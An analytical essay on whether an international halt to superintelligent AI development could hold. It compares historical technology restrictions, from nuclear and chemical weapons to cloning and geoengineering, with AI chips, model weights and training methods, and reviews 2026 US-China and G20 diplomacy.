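In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physics allowed anyone to build a nuclear weapon at home with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and no government could stop them all by ordinary policing.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes in advance and at cooperating. He describes an extreme form of prevention in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of forbidden work, and officers respond. He doesn't claim that this would be desirable overall, and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant, but he thinks it might be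 necessary for survival in a world where such a discovery has been made.

Bostrom agrees that someone will always want to misuse a sufficiently dangerous technology, but he treats this as a reason for much stronger control. MIRI's researchers want a halt partly to avoid having to choose between such control and the risk of misuse. They say that if AI methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked.

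### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a different approach. During the Cold War, neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack, because the other could destroy it in return. As Hatz explains, the paper adapted this idea into "mutual assured AI malfunction". In this scheme, no country would try to gain dominance through superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles.

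This plan needs no treaty, so nobody can defeat it by finding a loophole or withdrawing. It also relies on sabotage, which governments already use. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with a computer virus long before they bombed the plants.

But a rival must know when to strike. A nuclear launch is visible within minutes, while an AI project advances gradually and nobody can see which training run will be decisive. Sabotage would fail if it came too late and could start a war over a harmless model if it came too early. Hidden sites are a problem here, as they are for a halt, but there would be no inspectors to help find them. After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of the uranium, and copies of a model's weights would be far easier to move.

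The draft also relies on force in the end. Unlike the other plan, though, a treaty would define violations in advance, provide for inspections, and leave time for sanctions before any government considered an attack.

### Objections to the power and cost of a halt

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, the libertarian magazine *Reason*'s response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their programme "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It argues that a research ban enforced by armed international bodies would keep the world on a permanent war footing and sacrifice benefits to health and productivity. It also rejects their diagnosis, arguing that they wrongly treat understanding the world and acting on it as a single ability.

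Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, which would be a worse concentration of power than any inspectorate. This reply is convincing only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that would be giving up some freedom now to prevent a loss they think is unlikely.

The draft also concentrates power in two countries. The United States and China, the only members of the Executive Council, could amend the agreement for everyone, while other governments could only make recommendations. A laboratory in Brazil or India would need both American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run. Hatz notes that critics have long complained that nuclear controls let a club of advanced states hold the rest back, and AI has many more civilian uses than uranium. Adding members to the council would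 make it fairer but would also give each new member a veto.

Of a halt's drawbacks, the lost benefits are the hardest to estimate. The founders of Mechanize would measure each year of delay by the lives that better medicine could have saved. The exceptions for medical AI would preserve some of these benefits, though a general-purpose model might make discoveries that a specialised one would miss. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would give up valuable abilities, hurt investors and surrender the American lead. They think these losses are worth bearing because people can recover from them but not from extinction. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely disaster is, which inspections can't determine.

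### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because President Trump now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese announcement still refers to AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

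The channel will need rules about what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting them to each other. Chris McGuire, the former US official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

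The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told other leaders "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would check this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

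Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, but admits the world can't wait that long to act. Trump had already written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

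Neither the compact nor the talks with China would limit training or count chips. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and hotlines, then notice of large training runs, and finally limits. By that measure, diplomats have begun the first steps.

National laws could lay some of the groundwork before an international halt. Barnett recommends that governments require every new AI chip to prove its location, which would make a later halt much easier to verify. The Chip Security Act, now attached to the American defence bill, is a step toward this, but it would accept a sworn statement. Barnett wants a check that the owner can't switch off, so that a chip would stop working if it couldn't prove where it was.

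## Why some restrictions held and others failed

Barnett and colleagues think a restriction fails when breaking it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. The older cases suggest that other factors matter too, such as whether a few suppliers control the technology, whether anyone notices a breach, and how other governments respond. The ratings in this table are rough, and a historian could reasonably change several.

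| Restriction | Payoff to a violator | Substitutes | Ease of copying | Chokepoint | Visibility of a breach | Form of the rule | Response to breaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery | moderate | older machines | hard without skilled workers | workshops, never used | low | list, later licences | fines, then repeal | failed |
| US encryption | small for the exporter | foreign software | trivial | none | high, but too late | threshold | dropped prosecution, then repeal | failed |
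| Battleships | large | aircraft carriers | very hard | shipyards | high | threshold | little | held for 14 years, then lapsed |
| Nuclear weapons | very large | a nuclear-armed ally | very hard | uranium and plutonium plants | medium | ban with inspections | sanctions, better inspections, war | mostly held |
| Chemical weapons | small for major powers | other weapons | moderate | none | medium | purpose-based, plus lists | sanctions, longer lists | mostly held |
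| Biological weapons | uncertain | other weapons | easy | none | very low | purpose-based | almost none | broken on a huge scale |
| Human cloning | small and slow | IVF | hard and risky | clinics | low unless announced | national bans | none needed so far | held so far |
| Embryo editing | small | embryo screening | moderate | clinics | low unless announced | national bans | prison, new laws | one known offender |

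### Payoff, chokepoints and inspection

How much people stand to gain from a technology is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether restrictions on it will hold. Nuclear weapons offered more than anything else in the table, yet most countries that could have built them did not. The encryption controls failed faster than any of the others, even though Philip Zimmermann gained so little from strong encryption that he gave his program, PGP, away.

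Chokepoints and visibility better explain what happened with PGP and nuclear weapons. Anyone could copy PGP, while a would-be nuclear power had to build a large plant that others might detect. But these factors don't explain why nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, which a private clinic could hide fairly easily. The small payoff and the medical risk explain that much better.

A fairer test compares different rules for the same weapon, because the payoff then stays roughly constant. Mauricio Baker made this comparison for three types of nuclear treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The strongest widely used inspection system for each type has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had serious ones. A bomb was worth about as much to Iraq under the old inspections as under the new ones, so payoff can't explain the improvement.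 Some of the improvement may come from selection, since a government that plans to cheat can refuse the stricter system, as Iran has. Undiscovered failures would also be missing from Baker's count.

The two explanations are compatible. Payoff mostly affects how many actors try to get round a restriction and how hard they try, while chokepoints and inspection affect each actor's chance of success. Under the formula for many attempts, a payoff that attracts ten times as many actors does not raise the chance that any of them succeeds if better controls cut each actor's chance to a tenth. Controls therefore have to be stronger when the payoff is large. Responding to violations can help in both ways, because sanctions reduce what a violator gains and repairs make the next attempt harder.

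Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reached a similar conclusion after studying a wider set of attempts to ban or regulate weapons. They attribute success or failure to desirability (how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people find it) and feasibility (whether social and political conditions make an agreement workable).

One breach can also lead to another. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when many actors can get the technology and when one party's defection gives others a reason to follow. McNamara expected India's interest in a bomb to depend on China's. India tested a nuclear device ten years after China did, and Pakistan built weapons in response to India's.

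### What eight cases cannot settle

Eight cases are too few to separate this many influences, especially when several occur together. Nuclear weapons have both the largest payoff in the table and the tightest chokepoint. To tell which matters more, a researcher would need a technology that offered a huge advantage, was easy to copy, and had been under an international ban for decades, but the table doesn't contain one. The literature on nuclear lessons for AI has the same problem. Hatz reports that some of its contributors warn that they are arguing from a single case and cannot test what would have happened otherwise.

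Erdil and Besiroglu were more cautious in 2023, before they co-founded Mechanize. They wrote that there is little record of governments regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold, because hardly any such technologies have existed. They expected AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which is only partly effective, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They thought regulation could prevent explosive economic growth but probably wouldn't.

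People also disagree about what counts as success. Barnett and colleagues see nine nuclear-armed countries as a failure, but Kennedy would have seen that number as a triumph in 1963. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than the technology itself. The nuclear case fits that description, since both sides accept the same list of countries.

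Most of the cases also concern the spread of something that already existed, whereas a halt on superintelligence would have to prevent its invention. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried something closer to this by urging colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. According to one study that Hatz reviews, his success was limited or ambiguous at best. But he was relying on persuasion, with no law or inspectors to enforce the secrecy.

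In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, Jeffrey Heninger argues that it is much easier to stop a technology from being invented than to stop it from spreading. In most industries, new work happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom moves abroad. Spread is harder to stop because someone copying a technology already has the design and knows that it works. After American regulators made new reactors uneconomical, research suffered worldwide, and countries that build nuclear plants today still use designs from before 1970. This is encouraging for a halt to AI development, although electricity companies had coal and gas to fall back on. Heninger also concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than work on most new technologies.

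### Kevin Kelly's 40 prohibitions

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he reports finding about 40, counting official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a culture. A few lasted a century or more. Ming China banned ships for exploration for 300 years, Italy banned silk reeling for 200, and Japan outlawed guns for 100. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, found that later bans were shorter, and concluded that a ban can only postpone a technology.

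However, his chart includes only bans that have ended. A chart drawn in 2000 can include a ban from 1950 only if it lasted 50 years or less, whereas a ban from 1500 could have lasted 500 years. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if newer bans were lasting as long as older ones.

Suppose that governments begin four bans in each of the years 1700, 1800, 1900 and 1980, and that the four always last 10, 50, 150 and 250 years. The true average is 115 years in every period. Someone who counts the finished bans in 2000 would get these results:

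| Year the bans began | Lengths of those that had ended by 2000 | Average on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 10, 50, 150 and 250 years | 115 years |
| 1800 | 10, 50 and 150 years | 70 years |
| 1900 | 10 and 50 years | 30 years |
| 1980 | 10 years | 10 years |

The usual remedy is to include bans that are still in force and record that each has lasted at least as long as it has so far. Medical researchers do the same with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. In the example, two of the four bans from 1900 are still in force, so half of that group has lasted more than 100 years, the same share as in the group from 1700.

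Kelly's method leaves out the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the bans on cloning, because they are all still in force. These restrictions include most of the successes in the comparison of eight cases. Kelly's chart would slope downwards whether or not bans were getting shorter, so it is not evidence that they are. They may still be getting shorter, as he suggests, because technologies become obsolete faster than they used to.

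Kelly's observation that a technology banned in one place will thrive in another does not depend on the chart. It fits the case of British machinery well but is less relevant to a ban that all the main producers join.

### Technologies that nobody built

Kelly's list includes only restrictions that ended. Matthijs Maas, in the Verfassungsblog essay where he counted abandoned nuclear programmes, collected technologies that people delayed or gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

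Maas thinks lists like this are probably too short, because technologies that were never built are easy to forget. Even when records survive, people tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The two catalogues also differ on basic facts, such as the length of the Japanese ban on guns, which Kelly puts at a century and Maas at 250 years.

In another essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas objects to dismissing examples from older societies on the grounds that they were not truly technological. Anyone who excludes every society that took an unusual path will find that all the others took the same one. Maas accepts that recent societies may teach us more about our own, but would include the older cases and then decide how much weight each deserves.

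A list of abandoned projects can also make restraint look more common than it was, because some of the projects were bad ideas. Engineers who worked on nuclear-powered aircraft had to shield the crew from a reactor without making the plane too heavy to be useful, and long-range missiles then removed much of the need for such a plane. Maas acknowledges that governments dropped some technologies because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. But Maas also finds that in a few cases, real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

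In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by looking for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Heninger has studied three such cases.

**Geoengineering** here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but no country has tried it. Until 2006 researchers published only one or two papers a year on it, because most climate scientists considered it taboo. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Environmental groups still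 helped stop both outdoor experiments that scientists proposed between 2010 and 2023. Governments were then reluctant to use a method nobody had tested outdoors.

This restraint may be weakening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that people increasingly present geoengineering as a possible emergency remedy. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide without official permission. It released some of them in Mexico, which then announced a ban. As in other cases, someone found a way around the restraint but changed very little, because the amounts were far too small to affect the climate.

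**Nuclear power** met much more resistance in some countries than in others. Italy banned it, while France built many plants. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut construction costs by a steady proportion. Once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

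In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran the first one for Covid-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts attributes much of this caution to the incentives of ethics boards and regulators, who get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but little credit if it goes well.

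These cases show that institutions can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars a year or more, sometimes without any treaty or police. They are weaker evidence that restrictions can withstand private incentives to break them, as AI Impacts says, because it is unclear who could have collected the money. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering's net benefit to one large country is only about $10 billion a year, a small fraction of the worldwide total. An AI company can charge its customers directly, so its incentive is stronger relative to the total benefit.

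According to Heninger, most of the worldwide pauses on record have lasted roughly 50 years. This figure has the same limitation as Kelly's chart. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the resistance to geoengineering and to challenge trials from 1974, and both were continuing 49 years later, when AI Impacts compiled the list in 2023. Roughly 50 years is therefore a minimum for such cases, and nobody yet knows how much longer they will last.

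Kelly counted only restrictions that had ended, and AI Impacts looked for ones that had worked, so neither result shows what share of restrictions succeed. To measure that, someone would have to list technologies before knowing what happened to them. McNamara's 1963 study did this for nuclear weapons, listing eight countries that might build them, and three did. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 56% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls *Wired* telling readers in the late 1990s to get used to human cloning. All three forecasts overestimated how far a technology would spread. But people quote old forecasts partly because they were wrong, so a fair test would also need the ones that came true.

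### Where AI fits

Advanced AI doesn't match any single older case, because its parts behave so differently.

| Part of AI | Ease of copying | Chokepoint | Visibility of a breach | Closest older case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | very hard | a few manufacturers | high for large data centres, low for small clusters | enrichment plants |
| Model weights | trivial | the developer, until someone publishes or steals them | high for publication, low for theft | encryption code |
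| Training methods | easy | none | very low | none |

**Chips** resemble enrichment plants because few companies can make them and each smuggled chip gives the smuggler only one chip. Peter Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factory is much easier than finding those already sold. He suggests that governments discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Scher and colleagues explain that monitoring is feasible largely because chip production is so complex and centralised. The draft treaty for a halt would therefore also restrict research into new ways of making chips that inspectors could not track.

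Chips also have a much shorter useful life than uranium, which stays usable for millions of years. They wear out and newer models soon outperform them, so a smuggled stock loses much of its value within several years unless smugglers keep adding to it. But chips have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

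Model weights resemble encryption code because one published copy can supply everyone. But PGP's author wanted people to have the program, whereas a company that keeps its weights private has a commercial reason to guard them, so it would at least help a restriction on publishing or exporting them to hold.

The **benefits** of AI are at least as large as those of major weapons, because AI offers economic as well as military advantages. Enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that AI has no obvious plateau. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which supports a halt, concedes that comparable technologies often offered modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful well before development would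 have to stop. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a project had no profitable intermediate stage, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. These conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Controls on AI would therefore have to work better than nuclear controls to achieve the same result.

Agreement on inspections may be hard to reach as well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification. Biological research involves private companies as well as governments, researchers all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons apply to AI software, though the second is much weaker for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips.

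**Training methods** have no close match among the older cases. Enrichment technology also improved, but far more slowly. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that plants of the wartime type needed for the same work, an improvement that took decades. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the lowest of the common estimates, a fiftyfold drop takes about three and a half years. At the highest estimate, a factor of 60, the same drop takes less than a year.

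AI also has no known equivalent of the minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the human brain reaches human-level ability with very little energy and data, so in principle a machine could too. They expect the first such machines to need far more, but see no reason the requirement could not eventually fall to the brain's level or below. As it fell, enforcing a limit would require ever closer surveillance.

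Heninger expects this progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. Nuclear power partly supports this, since its costs stopped falling when companies built fewer plants. But engineers learned to build reactors cheaply by building full-sized ones, while AI researchers can develop many of their improvements on a few chips. A pause would probably slow AI research less than the drop in plant construction slowed reactor design, unless governments also restricted the research.
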